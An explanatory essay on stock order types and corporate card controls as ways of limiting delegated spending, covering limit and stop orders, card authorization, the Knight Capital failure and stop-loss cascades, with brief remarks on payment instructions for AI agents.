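# Brokerage order types and corporate card controls as languages for delegated spending

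## How people let others spend their money

Order types and card controls are standard instructions that let one party spend another's money within stated limits. Customers use order types to tell a stockbroker how price and timing govern a trade. A limit order, for instance, sets the worst price the customer will accept. Companies use card controls to restrict spending on the payment cards they hand out. A spending cap limits the amount, and a merchant category code, a four-digit label for a merchant's type of business, can be used to restrict the card to certain kinds of seller. These instructions are short and chosen from a small menu, and a computer can check most of them without needing the reasons behind them. Payment companies are now writing similar instructions for AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf.

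Suppose the owner of a small company has $250 to spend and wants someone else to do the buying. The owner can tell a broker to buy 25 shares of a listed company at no more than $10 each. The owner can give an employee a company card with a $250 cap and ask for a desk chair. Or the owner can ask an AI agent to find the chair online and pay for it. In each case, someone else spends the owner's money in the owner's absence, on terms the owner set beforehand.

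### Principals, delegates and enforcement points

The owner is the principal, the person or organisation whose money or authority is being used. The broker, the employee and the AI agent are delegates, who act for the principal. Lawyers say "agent" where this account says "delegate". The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as arising when a principal agrees that another person shall act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and that person consents. The University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2025) emphasises the effect on outsiders in its definition, which gives the agent power to change the principal's legal relations. For example, if the broker buys shares for the owner, the owner owns them and owes the price.

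A delegate in this legal sense must stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions. The extent of that authority depends on what the delegate reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said and done. This standard lets a human delegate fill gaps with common sense. For example, an employee asked to buy a desk chair can assume it should fit an adult. The law also protects the other party to the deal. If something the owner did leads a shop to reasonably believe that the employee has authority, the shop can hold the owner to the purchase (the American Law Institute calls this apparent authority). So an owner who mentioned a spending limit only to the employee may still have to pay the shop for a purchase that exceeds it.

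An enforcement point helps here because it is a system that checks every proposed transaction and can refuse it before it takes effect. If the bank behind the card declines a $400 charge, the charge fails regardless of what the employee remembered or the shop believed. However, the bank's computer compares amounts and codes with stored limits and cannot apply the legal test of reasonable belief. The delegate's discretion consists of the choices the instruction does not settle.

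### The path of a stock order

An online stock order goes first to the customer's broker, though many people who trade online assume it goes straight to the market. *How Online Stock Trading Works*, a guide from FINRA, the body that regulates American brokerage firms, follows an order for 25 shares. The broker checks the order against legal requirements and its own policies, then decides how to execute it. It may fill the order itself or send it to an exchange, an alternative trading system (a venue that trades stocks without being an exchange), or a wholesale dealer, which often sells from its own inventory.

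A broker with direct access to an exchange must check orders before they enter the market, under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, adopted in November 2010. According to the SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), the controls must stop orders that would take a customer over a preset credit threshold, fall outside set price or size parameters, or look like duplicates. The checks apply whether a trader typed the order or a program generated it. The broker must keep the financial controls under its own direct and exclusive control, so the customer cannot loosen them. Credit thresholds can still be raised temporarily. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* includes among its effective practices "hard" blocks on bond orders that would breach a threshold, and a documented procedure for raising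 a credit threshold during the day and restoring it afterwards.

These controls exist to protect the broker and the market from ruinous orders. They do little for an owner who typed the wrong company's name. A mistaken $250 order is far below any plausible credit threshold, so it goes through.

The owner's terms apply at execution. According to the SEC's *Understanding Order Types*, a buy limit order can execute only at the limit price or lower, so an owner who sets a $10 limit either gets the shares at $10 or less or doesn't get them. There may also be sellers for only some of the 25 shares.

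The outcome comes back in an execution report, a standard electronic message about the state of an order. The codes that Cboe, a large American exchange operator, lists in *Execution Report Message Fields* include new, partial fill, fill, canceled and rejected. A broker's software can therefore distinguish an order that is still waiting from one that has failed, and act accordingly. OnixS, a maker of trading software, says the report gives the order's state as the broker understands it and does not replace the end-of-day confirmation.

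The customer gets a simpler notice with the number of shares, the price and the total. Within one business day a separate firm checks that buyer and seller have recorded the same price, quantity and proceeds, and then moves the shares and the money. Commissions and fees aside, the owner pays the execution price.

### The path of a card payment

Suppose the employee now pays the furniture shop with the company card. *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions* (Herbst-Murphy, 2013) describes how such a payment works, drawing on a meeting between Mastercard and Federal Reserve staff. The shop is the merchant, its bank is the acquirer, and the bank that gave the company its card is the issuer. The network, here Mastercard, carries messages between the two banks and sets the rules, but it does not issue cards or lend to cardholders.

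The merchant sends the card details and the amount to the acquirer, which passes them through the network to the issuer. The issuer checks that the card is valid and that the account is open, is in good standing, and has enough buying power. Fraud checks run at several points along the way. Within seconds, an approval or a decline returns to the merchant by the same route. This decision, called the card authorization, is where all the company's rules on how its employee may spend are enforced.

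Companies can add their own rules at this moment. *Issuing for agents*, payment provider Stripe's guide to giving cards to AI agents, describes a request that reaches the company's server before each charge goes through. By default, the server has two seconds to approve or decline before Stripe applies the card's default rules. The sample request includes the amount, the merchant's name, category code, city and country, and labels the company attached to the card earlier, such as an order number or the name of an allowed supplier. The company can use those labels to check whether the merchant fits the task, but the request doesn't include a description of the goods, so the company can't tell from it whether the agent is buying a chair or a coffee table.

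An approval puts a hold on the cardholder's funds or credit but doesn't pay the merchant, who stores a record of the sale. Clearing comes later, when the merchant submits the final amount. Merchants typically send their stored sales to the acquirer in a batch at least once a day, and the network sorts the records by issuer. The issuer matches each record to its authorization, drops the hold and posts the cleared amount to the account. In settlement, the banks pay each other lump sums that net each bank's debits against its credits. The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works* also separates authorization from the later clearing and settlement of card payments to federal agencies.

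The authorized and settled amounts can differ, for example when a diner adds a tip after the restaurant has run the card or a merchant processes the wrong figure. In Stripe's worked example, the issuer authorized $75 and the merchant settled $92. By then the issuer generally can't refuse the payment, because Mastercard's rules, as Herbst-Murphy describes them, require issuers to honor valid transactions that arrive on time. The company can still dispute the extra $17, but must do so within 110 days of clearing. A cap that the issuer checks at authorization therefore limits the amount the merchant proposed, which is usually but not always the amount the company pays. Most PIN purchases outside Europe avoided this problem at the time of Herbst-Murphy's account, because a single message both authorized and cleared the payment.

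An AI agent can buy the owner's chair with a card of this kind, and the payment follows the same path. The newer instrument is the mandate, which Kaushik, chief technology officer of the standards body FIDO Alliance, describes as a cryptographically signed object that captures what a user has authorized an agent to do. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification that Google contributed to the FIDO Alliance, requires the merchant and the payment provider each to verify the relevant mandate before the purchase completes, using deterministic code rather than a language model.

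### What an instruction can fix

FINRA's *3260. Discretionary Accounts* requires a broker to get a customer's written authorization before exercising discretion in an account. It makes an exception for discretion over price or time when the customer has ordered "a definite amount of a specified security". The rule thus distinguishes four terms in an instruction: the item, the amount, the price and the time. The venue can be a fifth term, since the SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013) notes that customers may be able to direct a trade to a particular exchange or dealer, sometimes for a charge.

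| Term | In a stock order | On a company card |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What | A named security | No direct term; the type of merchant stands in for the goods |
| 2. How much | A number of shares | A sum of money, per transaction or over a period |
| 3. At what price | A limit per share, or the best price available | No separate term; only the total counts |
| 4. When | For the day, until canceled, or at once | A single-use card, or a cap that renews each month |
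| 5. With whom | A chosen exchange or dealer | Permitted merchant categories, or a named merchant |
| 6. Open: the delegate's judgment | Where to send the order, if the customer has not chosen | Which chair, and whether it is worth the money |

A quantity and a price limit together bound the total cost of an order. An order to buy 25 shares at no more than $10 each can cost at most $250 before fees. Without the price limit, the total has no bound. The SEC gives the example of a market order for 1,000 shares when the stock is at $3.00, where half may execute at $3.00 and the rest at a higher price. A card cap bounds the total directly but doesn't restrict quantity or unit price, so the issuer can't distinguish one $250 chair from ten $25 stools.

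An issuer can check a per-purchase cap against the purchase alone, but to enforce a monthly cap it needs a running total of the month's charges. Issuers can keep that total because every authorization on the card passes through them. When AI agents make the purchases, the record may have to span several companies. In a draft framework, EMVCo (2026), the body that manages technical specifications for card payments, singles out recurring purchases and cumulative budgets as cases that may need a shared record of what the consumer authorized.

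The sixth entry is the only one that nobody writes down. Even a tight order, such as one to buy 25 shares at $10 or less, usually leaves the broker to choose the venue. The law requires the broker to seek the best terms reasonably available, a duty the SEC calls best execution. In the SEC's example, a customer is selling 500 shares at a quoted $20. Another venue might pay $20.05 a share, or $25 more in total, but the extra time could lead to a worse price, and the broker has to weigh the possible gain against that risk. Brokers must periodically assess the competing venues and disclose each quarter where they send a significant share of their orders. These reviews happen after the trades, and the order itself has no field for good judgment that a computer could check beforehand.

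A purchase on the company card can follow the owner's instruction and pass the issuer's checks without being what the owner wanted. Suppose the owner wants a chair in which someone with a bad back can work all day, and instructs the issuer to allow only furniture shops, up to $250. The issuer can verify that the merchant has a furniture code and that the proposed amount is within the cap. If the employee buys a $240 glass coffee table instead of a chair, the purchase meets the instruction and passes both checks.

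Even so, investors use order types to make millions of online stock trades a day, and companies rely on card controls when they issue cards. It is not obvious why these instructions have lasted when they capture so little of what a principal wants. It is also unclear what they would need in order to work when the delegate is an AI agent, or when the action has no price to limit, such as sending a message or deleting a file.

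## Limit orders: fixing price, quantity and duration

The simplest order, a market order, fixes the quantity and leaves the price open. An investor who sends one for 1,000 shares asks the broker to buy them at the best available price, and usually gets them at once. That price can differ from the last traded price on the investor's screen, as the SEC warns, because other buyers may already have taken the shares offered at the earlier price. The risk is greater for orders sent while the market is closed. FINRA's *Order Up! Six Common Types of Stock Orders* notes that breaking news can move the price before an order sent overnight executes.

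A limit order adds a price. Every order also has an expiry, which is the end of the trading day unless the investor chooses otherwise. With a price, a quantity and an expiry, a computer can test any proposed trade. Let L be the limit price, Q the number of shares ordered, T the time the order expires and F the number of shares bought so far. A purchase of q shares at price p and time t passes only if:

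- p ≤ L
- F + q ≤ Q
- t ≤ T

For a sale, the price condition becomes p ≥ L and the other two stay the same. The computer can read the price from the proposed trade and the time from a clock. To check the quantity, it also needs F, a running count that it must update after every fill.

A limit order may go unfilled even if the market reaches its price. In FINRA's example, an investor holds a stock that trades at $58 and places an order to sell at $60 or more. If the price reaches $60, the exchange works through waiting orders in sequence, and the buyers may run out before it gets to this investor's order.

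### A 1,000-share order, step by step

An exchange keeps an order book, a list of waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. Suppose sellers are offering 300 shares of a stock at $49.90, 400 at $50.00 and 500 at $50.40. An investor sends an order to buy 1,000 shares with a limit of $50.

The exchange matches the order with the cheapest offers first. The investor gets 300 shares at $49.90 and 400 at $50.00, for a total of $34,970. The next offer, at $50.40, is above the $50 limit, so the buying stops. This is a partial fill, and the remaining 300 shares can stay in the book as an order to buy at $50. A market order would also have bought the last 300 shares at $50.40, bringing the total to $50,090 for all 1,000.

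What happens to the other 300 shares depends on the order's time in force and on any instruction about partial fills. Suppose a new seller offers 200 shares at $50 that afternoon, and another offers 100 at $50 the next morning. Under the definitions in the SEC's bulletin, the same order then has five different outcomes.

| Term | Bought at once | What happens next | Total bought |
|---|---|---|---|
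| Day | 700 | 200 more in the afternoon; the last 100 lapse at the close | 900 |
| Good-till-canceled | 700 | 200 more in the afternoon and 100 the next morning | 1,000 |
| Immediate-or-cancel | 700 | The other 300 lapse immediately | 700 |
| Fill-or-kill | 0 | The whole order lapses immediately | 0 |
| All-or-none, left open overnight | 0 | The order waits until 1,000 shares are on offer at $50 or less | 1,000, if the earlier offers still stand the next morning |

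The day, good-till-canceled and immediate-or-cancel versions differ only in T. An immediate-or-cancel order expires almost as soon as it arrives, while a good-till-canceled order can stay open for as long as the broker permits. Fill-or-kill and all-or-none also change the quantity condition, because the investor will accept only the full 1,000 shares. That protects someone who has no use for 700 shares, but it means passing up 700 when only that many are available. While an all-or-none buyer waits for the full amount, someone else may buy those 700.

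Small investors rarely see a partial fill. In *Retail Limit Orders*, Anand, Samadi and colleagues (2024) studied more than 27 million orders that individual customers of 19 American brokers placed in May 2020. The median limit order was for 25 shares, and orders that small tend to fill completely or not at all. Fewer than 0.5% of the limit orders filled in part.

### What the limit leaves out

The $50 limit is a reservation price, the highest price the investor will accept. A broker can learn little from it about what the investor is trying to achieve, because two buyers can send the same order for different reasons. One may think the shares are worth exactly $50 and be content to miss them at $50.01. Another may think they are worth $60 and have set the limit only as protection against a sudden jump, and would be annoyed to lose the shares over one cent.

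The limit also doesn't require the best available price. A purchase at $50 would satisfy it even if another seller were offering the same shares at $49.90. The investor in the example paid $49.90 for the first 300 shares because the exchange matches the cheapest offers first. The broker's separate duty of best execution also favors the lower price. A market order requires the best available price but sets no maximum.

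The order also has no term for the investor's reasons. Suppose the investor wanted the shares because the company seemed likely to win a large contract. At 11 a.m. the company announces that it has lost the contract, and the share price quickly falls to $47. The investor's offer to buy 300 more at $50 is still in the book, and someone sells to it. The trade is within the order's limits on price, quantity and duration, so the exchange has followed the instruction exactly, but the investor has paid $900 too much for shares they probably no longer want.

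### The cost of leaving an order open

Economists describe this risk as an option that the investor gives away. A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price during a set period, and people normally pay for it. Copeland and Galai, in *Information Effects on the Bid‐Ask Spread* (1983), applied the idea to market-makers, the dealers who offer to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. By quoting those prices, a dealer in effect gives a put and a call (the matching right to buy) to anyone with better information. The dealer loses money to informed traders and has to use the gap between the two prices to earn it back from people who trade for other reasons. In the model, this gap widens as the share price and its volatility rise, and narrows when trading is more active.

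An investor with an open buy order is in a similar position, because anyone may sell to the investor at L until the order expires or the investor cancels it. If the shares are worth V, an informed seller gains L − V per share when V is below L, and doesn't sell when V is above L. In the contract example, bad news costs the investor $3 a share. If good news had raised the value to $53, no informed seller would have sold at $50, and the investor would have missed the gain. In return for this risk, the investor gets a chance to buy below the current asking price.

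The option is worth more to other traders the longer it lasts, so the choice of T matters as much as the choice of L. An immediate-or-cancel order gives them almost no time to act on news, while a good-till-canceled order that its owner has forgotten may give them weeks. Traders call such an order stale when its price no longer reflects what is known about the stock.

Linnainmaa (2010), in *Do Limit Orders Alter Inferences about Investor Performance and Behavior?*, combined simulations with the trading records of all individual investors in Finland. These investors lost money around earnings announcements and did poorly after they traded. They also tended to trade against recent price moves and to sell shares that had risen while keeping those that had fallen, a habit called the disposition effect. Linnainmaa found that limit orders explained a large part of all these patterns. A preference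 for limit orders among investors with these biases did not appear to explain the results.

According to the abstract of a November 2005 version of the study, reprinted in Mabry's (2006) *Here's Your Hot, Steaming, Jumbo Platter of Research*, individuals' limit orders that executed in the first two minutes after an earnings announcement lost an average of 2.5% that same day. Institutions reacted to the news and traded against orders that households had left open.

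The mechanism also makes it hard to infer investors' intentions from their trades. Varma (2012), in *Market microstructure*, describes individuals who have placed both buy and sell limit orders. When well-informed traders start buying on good news, the individuals' sell orders fill and their buy orders do not. The individuals then appear to have chosen to sell on good news, though they may have had no leaning either way. The disposition effect can arise similarly. An investor who bought at $55 and left an order to sell at $60 can only sell at a gain under that order, whatever the investor thinks about losses.

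Even so, limit orders are not necessarily a bad choice on average. Kelley and Tetlock (2011) found that shares that American individuals bought on balance through limit orders tended to do well over the following month. Those purchases followed price falls, which is consistent with the buyers being rewarded for trading when others wanted to sell. Dorn, Huberman and Sengmueller (2008), in *Correlated Trading and Returns*, found that limit orders from a German broker's clients also predicted later returns. They concluded that traders picking off retail limit orders could not fully explain why the clients traded alike.

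The newest evidence favours limit orders even more. Anand and colleagues compared limit orders that could not execute on arrival with orders that could, using a measure called implementation shortfall. For shares the investor buys, this is the difference between the price paid and the midpoint of the best buying and selling quotes when the order arrived. For shares the investor fails to buy, the measure generally uses the market price when the order ends in place of the price paid, so that missed trades count as a cost. Orders that could execute at once cost 1.1 basis points (hundredths of a percent) on average, while the limit orders saved about 8. After controlling for the stock, the day and market conditions, the limit orders were about 10 basis points cheaper, or $50 on a $50,000 purchase.

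About 65% of the shares in these limit orders traded, apparently because the orders stayed open for a long time. In the version published in March 2026, Anand and colleagues report that more than 60% of the limit orders stayed active for at least 10 minutes, far longer than the fleeting orders of high-speed traders. Even orders well away from the current price filled about half the time.

These savings are compatible with the losses Linnainmaa found, because implementation shortfall ignores what happens to the price after a fill. An investor who bids $50 when the midpoint is $50.20, and gets the shares, is counted as saving 20 cents a share even if the price drops to $47 an hour later. The American figures also come from a single month of fairly volatile trading, and the study found that volatility increases the advantage of limit orders. Stale orders are most dangerous around news, so an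 investor can avoid much of the danger by letting orders expire before a scheduled earnings announcement.

### The broker's own checks

An order can meet the investor's conditions and still fail the broker's credit check. If the investor's credit threshold is $40,000, the broker should reject an order for 1,000 shares at $50, which totals $50,000, even though its terms are clear. This pre-trade check is part of the SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5). According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule also covers brokers that let customers reach an exchange through the broker's access.

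The text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) also requires a threshold on the broker's own total exposure, and it applies the price and size checks to both single orders and orders over a short period. The price check catches a mistyped limit, which the limit order's own test cannot. If the investor types $500 instead of $50, a purchase at $400 is within the limit, and only a comparison with the current market price will reveal the error.

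Other controls must block people from trading securities that are off limits to them, and restrict the trading systems to approved users. The broker's surveillance staff must receive reports of trades immediately. The broker may sign a written contract delegating some of these regulatory checks, but not the financial ones, to a customer that is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. Each year the broker must review the whole system, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

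### Knight Capital's missing count

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost track of how many shares it had bought and sold. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to the firm's order router, a program that splits each customer order into smaller "child" orders and sends them to trading venues. Power Peg, an old function in the router, had once counted the shares that child orders obtained and stopped when the customer's order was full.

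Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting step to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new router code that reused an on-off marker that had formerly activated Power Peg. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with the marker reached that server on August 1, they started Power Peg, which ran without the counting step.

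In terms of the limit order test, the router behaved as if F stayed at zero, so there was always room for another trade. While filling 212 customer orders, it obtained more than 4 million executions in about 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system detected that the orders were full but did not pass this information to the router. The surplus trades left Knight with about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and owing about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. The trading also moved market prices, by more than 10% in 37 of the stocks.

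Knight did have a price control, which kept the limit on each order within 9.5% of the best market quote when the router received the order. But this control could not stop a large number of trades at ordinary prices, and it didn't apply to these 212 orders, because they had arrived before the market opened.

Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the surplus trades collected, but no automated system blocked new orders when the account exceeded it. Senior staff watched the positions grow on a monitoring tool that did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error in the router, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem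 worse because those servers then ran Power Peg too.

Several of Knight's systems checked customer orders before they reached the router. They could check the 212 customer orders, but not the millions of child orders that the router then created. The firm therefore had no adequate enforcement point between the router and the market.

Knight agreed to pay a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule. The SEC's order mentions two simple precautions Knight lacked. A second technician could have checked the installation and noticed the missed server, and an automated control could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

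## Stop and conditional orders: acting when something happens

Unlike a limit order, which can trade as soon as it reaches the exchange, a stop order does nothing until the share price reaches a level the investor chose in advance, called the stop price. Investors mostly use stops to limit losses on shares they own. Someone who holds a stock trading at $50 might tell the broker to sell if it falls to $45, so they don't have to keep watching the price.

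A stop order becomes a market order once the price reaches the stop price, according to the SEC bulletin *Stop, Stop-Limit, and Trailing Stop Orders*, which SEC staff updated in August 2026. A sell stop sits below the current price and a buy stop above it. Buy stops mainly serve short sellers, who have sold shares they don't own and lose money if the price rises.

A stop order can be described as a state machine, a process that is always in one of a few states and changes state when a particular event occurs.

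| State | What the broker does | What ends this state |
|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Compares the market price with the stop price | The price reaches the stop price, the order expires, or the investor cancels it |
| Triggered | Turns the stop into a market order | The market order goes out, normally at once |
| Market order | Sells at the best price available | The shares sell |

Once triggered, the order never becomes dormant again. If the price touches $45 and is back at $50 a minute later, the shares have probably been sold.

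The stop price determines only when the order triggers. If S is the stop price and m is the market price that the broker watches, a sell stop triggers when m ≤ S. Unlike a limit order, a plain stop order places no condition on the price of the trade itself, so a $45 stop price does not guarantee a sale at $45. Many individual investors assume it does, according to Dennis Dick, a trader who spoke for the CFA Institute, a body of investment professionals, at the SEC's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016).

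### One price gap, two orders

An investor who wants a guaranteed minimum price can use a stop-limit order, which becomes a limit order when it triggers. It sells only if m has reached the stop price S and a buyer will then pay at least the limit price L.

Suppose two investors each own 100 shares of a stock trading at $50. One places a stop order at $45, and the other places a stop-limit order with a stop price of $45 and a limit of $44. That evening the company reports a large loss, and the first trade the next morning is at $38, with no trades at prices in between.

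Both orders trigger at $38. The stop order becomes a market order and sells the 100 shares for about $3,800, which is $700 less than the investor would have received at $45. The stop-limit order becomes an order to sell at $44 or more, which no buyer is offering. Which investor does better depends on what the stock does next.

| Price of the stock | Stop at $45 | Stop at $45 with a $44 limit |
|---|---|---|
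| Opens at $38 | Sells for $3,800 | Does not sell |
| Then recovers to $44 | Already sold | Can sell for $4,400 |
| Or falls further, to $30 | Already sold | Still holds shares worth $3,000 |

The two prices in a stop-limit order can be further apart, as in the SEC's example of a stop price of $3.00 with a limit of $2.50. In the case above, a limit of $35 would have let the second investor sell at $38. But an investor who sets a lower limit agrees to accept a worse price, and no limit price can rule out both a bad sale and a failure to sell.

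Failing to sell can be the worse outcome for someone who isn't watching the market. Jeffrey Brown, a senior vice president at the broker Charles Schwab, told the SEC committee that a client might miss the next trade and be left with an unfilled limit order while the market kept falling. The client wouldn't know, because they had placed the stop to avoid watching the screen.

### Trailing stops

With a fixed stop, an investor whose shares have risen must keep raising the stop price by hand to protect the gain. A trailing stop does this automatically. For a sale, let H be the highest price since the investor entered the order, and d the distance, or trail, that the investor chose. The stop price at any moment is:

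S = H − d

The investor can also set the trail as a percentage, r, in which case S = H × (1 − r). H can rise but never fall, so the stop price can't fall either. For a purchase the rule is reversed, and the stop price is the lowest price since entry plus the trail.

In the SEC's example, an investor buys a stock at $20, waits until it reaches $22, and then enters a trailing stop with a trail of $1. The price climbs to $24 before falling. The rule works as follows, with some intermediate prices added to the example.

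| Market price | Highest price since entry (H) | Stop price (H − $1) |
|---|---|---|
| $22.00 | $22.00 | $21.00 |
| $23.00 | $23.00 | $22.00 |
| $24.00 | $24.00 | $23.00 |
| $23.50 | $24.00 | $23.00 |
| $23.00 | $24.00 | $23.00, and the order triggers |

If the shares sell at $23, the investor has made $3 a share. As with any stop, the actual price may differ.

A trailing stop's result depends on the path the price takes as well as where it ends up. If the stock dips from $24 to $23 and then climbs to $30, the trailing stop sells at about $23 and the investor misses the rise, whereas a fixed stop at $21 would not have triggered. The investor therefore needs a trail wider than the stock's ordinary fluctuations, and has to guess how large those are.

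### If-touched and linked orders

A market-if-touched order has the same structure as a stop, but its trigger is on the other side of the current price. It sells when the price rises to a chosen level or buys when the price falls to one. Suppose an investor wants to buy a $50 stock if it dips to $46. A limit order at $46 might miss the trade if the price touched that level only briefly. A market-if-touched order would almost certainly buy the shares, perhaps at $46.20. A limit-if-touched order becomes a limit order instead of a market order when triggered, so it would cap the price the investor pays.

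Trading software treats these as separate standard types. Trading Technologies' *New Order Single (D)* lists codes for stop, stop-limit, market-if-touched and limit-if-touched orders. It also has one field for a limit price and another for a stop order's trigger price, and a stop-limit order uses both.

Investors can also link orders, so that what happens to one changes another. Suppose an investor owns 100 shares at $50 and wants to sell them at $56 for a profit or at $45 to limit a loss. If the investor places two independent sell orders, the price might reach both levels and the broker might sell 200 shares. A one-cancels-other order cancels one order when the other fills. If one fills only in part, the broker needs to reduce the other by the same number of shares. The cancellation takes a moment, so in a very fast market both orders could still trade.

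In a one-triggers-other order, the second order stays dormant until the first one fills. A bracket order combines both kinds of link:

1. Buy 100 shares at $50 or less.
2. When that order fills, activate a limit order to sell at $56 and a stop order to sell at $45.
3. When either sale fills, cancel the other.

The investor has used one instruction to specify the purchase and two ways to exit it. The first trigger is easy to verify because the broker receives an execution report when the customer's order fills. The $45 trigger depends on events in the wider market, which brokers can measure in different ways.

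### Who observes the trigger

Either an exchange or a broker can hold a dormant stop order and watch for its trigger, but the broker usually does. Michael Coe of the SEC's trading and markets division told the 2016 committee that brokers held the vast majority of stop orders.

Whoever holds a stop order has to decide which price triggers it. The SEC's bulletin warns that some brokers use only the last sale price, while others use quotations, the prices at which people are offering to trade. Suppose a stock last sold at $45.10 and the highest bid then drops to $44.90. A sell stop at $45 triggers at a broker that uses bids but not at one that uses sale prices. If the next sale is at $45.30 and the stock keeps rising, the first broker's customer has sold and the second's still owns the shares, though both gave the same instruction.

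A single unusual trade can trigger a stop based on the last sale price, and a stop based on quotations can trigger when buyers briefly withdraw their bids, even if nobody has traded at the lower price.

FINRA's *Stop Orders*, a 2016 notice to brokers, describes a rule intended to reduce this confusion. Brokers may use the names "stop order" and "stop limit order" only for orders triggered by a transaction. They may offer orders with other triggers, such as a quotation, but must give them clearly different names and explain how they work before a customer places one. The SEC's advice to check with the broker still makes sense, since an investor may not notice the difference in names.

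Stop-order rules also have to define which transactions count. Under the rules of NYSE MKT, a sister exchange of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), a sell stop triggered when a trade occurred at or below the stop price. But according to the exchange's filing in the Federal Register (2015), odd-lot trades, which are usually for fewer than 100 shares, did not count. A sale of 50 shares at $44 would not have triggered a sell stop at $45.

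A precise trigger may still be a poor proxy for what the investor cares about. An investor might want to sell if the company's prospects get worse, and use a fall to $45 as the sign. The broker can verify the price but not the prospects. Coe pointed out that a brief fall can trigger a stop and then reverse, so the investor sells even though nothing fundamental has changed. Any instruction that depends on an outside event can have this problem, such as an order for a nurse to give a drug if a patient's temperature rises above a set level, or for an AI agent to buy when a price drops.

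### When many stops trigger together

Stop orders can also affect people who didn't place them. Suppose investors have left sell stops at $45.00, $44.80 and $44.60. A fall to $45 triggers the first group, and their market orders push the price to $44.80. That triggers the second group, whose sales push the price to $44.60 and trigger the third. Economists call this positive-feedback trading, because a fall in price leads to more selling. A limit order to buy has the opposite effect, since it adds a buyer as the price falls.

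*Stop-Loss Orders and Price Cascades in Currency Markets* (Osler, 2003) looked for such cascades in exchange rates. Economists had already developed a theory of them to explain the stock market crash of 1987. According to the theory, other traders may also add to a cascade because they can't see dormant stops and mistake a wave of stop selling for selling by people with bad news.

Traders were already familiar with the pattern. On March 7, 2002, the dollar fell by more than 3% against the yen. Osler quotes a Deutsche Bank account in which waves of stop-loss selling began when the rate broke ¥130.50 and again at ¥130. After the rate dropped below ¥129.80, it reached ¥129.40 within seconds. In an earlier version of the paper, Osler (2002) noted that some traders try to cause such moves, which they call "running the stops". This helps explain why NYSE MKT's rules barred its market-makers from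 using the exchange's system to find out about dormant stops.

Osler used the Royal Bank of Scotland's order book from August 1999 to April 2000 to find out where stops were likely to be. The book contained 9,655 orders worth more than $55 billion. About 43% were stop-loss orders, and the rest were take-profit orders, which tell a dealer to sell after a rise or buy after a fall. Among the stop-loss orders that the bank executed, sell orders tended to cluster just below round numbers and buy orders just above them. Take-profit orders clustered more heavily at the round numbers themselves.

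Osler then examined minute-by-minute quotes for three currency pairs from January 1996 to April 1998. If stops speed up price moves, rates should move faster after crossing a round number than after crossing an arbitrary one. For comparison, Osler drew 10,000 sets of 30 arbitrary exchange rates.

The dollar-mark rate moved an average of 0.061% in the 15 minutes after crossing a round number, compared with 0.054% after crossing an arbitrary number. The move was larger for round numbers in 51 of 58 ten-day periods, which would be very unlikely by chance. The other two currency pairs showed the same pattern.

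This result could mean only that each group of stops gives the price one small push. To test whether stops trigger one another in waves, Osler compared the effects of stop-loss and take-profit orders. Take-profit orders work against the current price move, so they shouldn't trigger one another. Rates turned back at round numbers unusually often, as expected where take-profit orders cluster, but this effect lost statistical significance in less than 30 minutes. The extra movement after rates crossed a round number was larger and remained significant for at least two hours, which fits the idea that some stops trigger others.

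The average effect is very small, as the difference between 0.061% and 0.054% is $70 on a $1 million position. However, rates crossed round numbers about five times a day, and traders told Osler that large cascades happened at most once a week, so the average mostly reflects crossings with no cascade. Osler didn't observe the cascades directly, and the order data come from a later period than the prices. Osler found two alternative explanations, central bank intervention and chaotic price movements, unlikely, but acknowledged that the statistics could not prove causation. Osler also didn't argue that stops were the main cause of large currency moves.

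### August 24, 2015

On August 24, 2015, stock prices were already falling around the world before American markets opened at 9:30 a.m., so stop orders did not start the decline. According to an SEC staff research note, summarized in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below its previous close. It was down 7.8% by 9:35 but had risen above its opening price by 9:40. In the first 15 minutes, more than a fifth of the companies in the index traded at least 10% below their previous close.

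Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of assets and trade like a single stock, had particular trouble. Exchanges automatically pause trading in a security when its price moves too far too quickly. Gerig and Murphy (2016) counted pauses in 302 of 1,569 ETFs in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*.

Market orders surged that morning. Wilson, Pearson and colleagues (2016), in *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility*, a report for the NYSE, found that the volume of shares traded through market orders between 9:30 and 10:00 was about 6.5 times the July average. On NYSE Arca, an affiliated electronic exchange that lists most ETFs, the volume for exchange-traded products was 7.7 times the July average. Meanwhile, according to the SEC staff, the number of shares quoted near the market price in the opening minutes was more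 than 70% below normal for the largest companies and more than 90% below normal for exchange-traded products.

The staff also examined NYSE Arca's auctions to restart trading after a pause. Daniel Gray, who presented the findings to the SEC committee, said that while the market was falling, market orders made up more than 90% of the significant imbalances in these auctions. During the recovery, more than 90% came from orders with limit prices.

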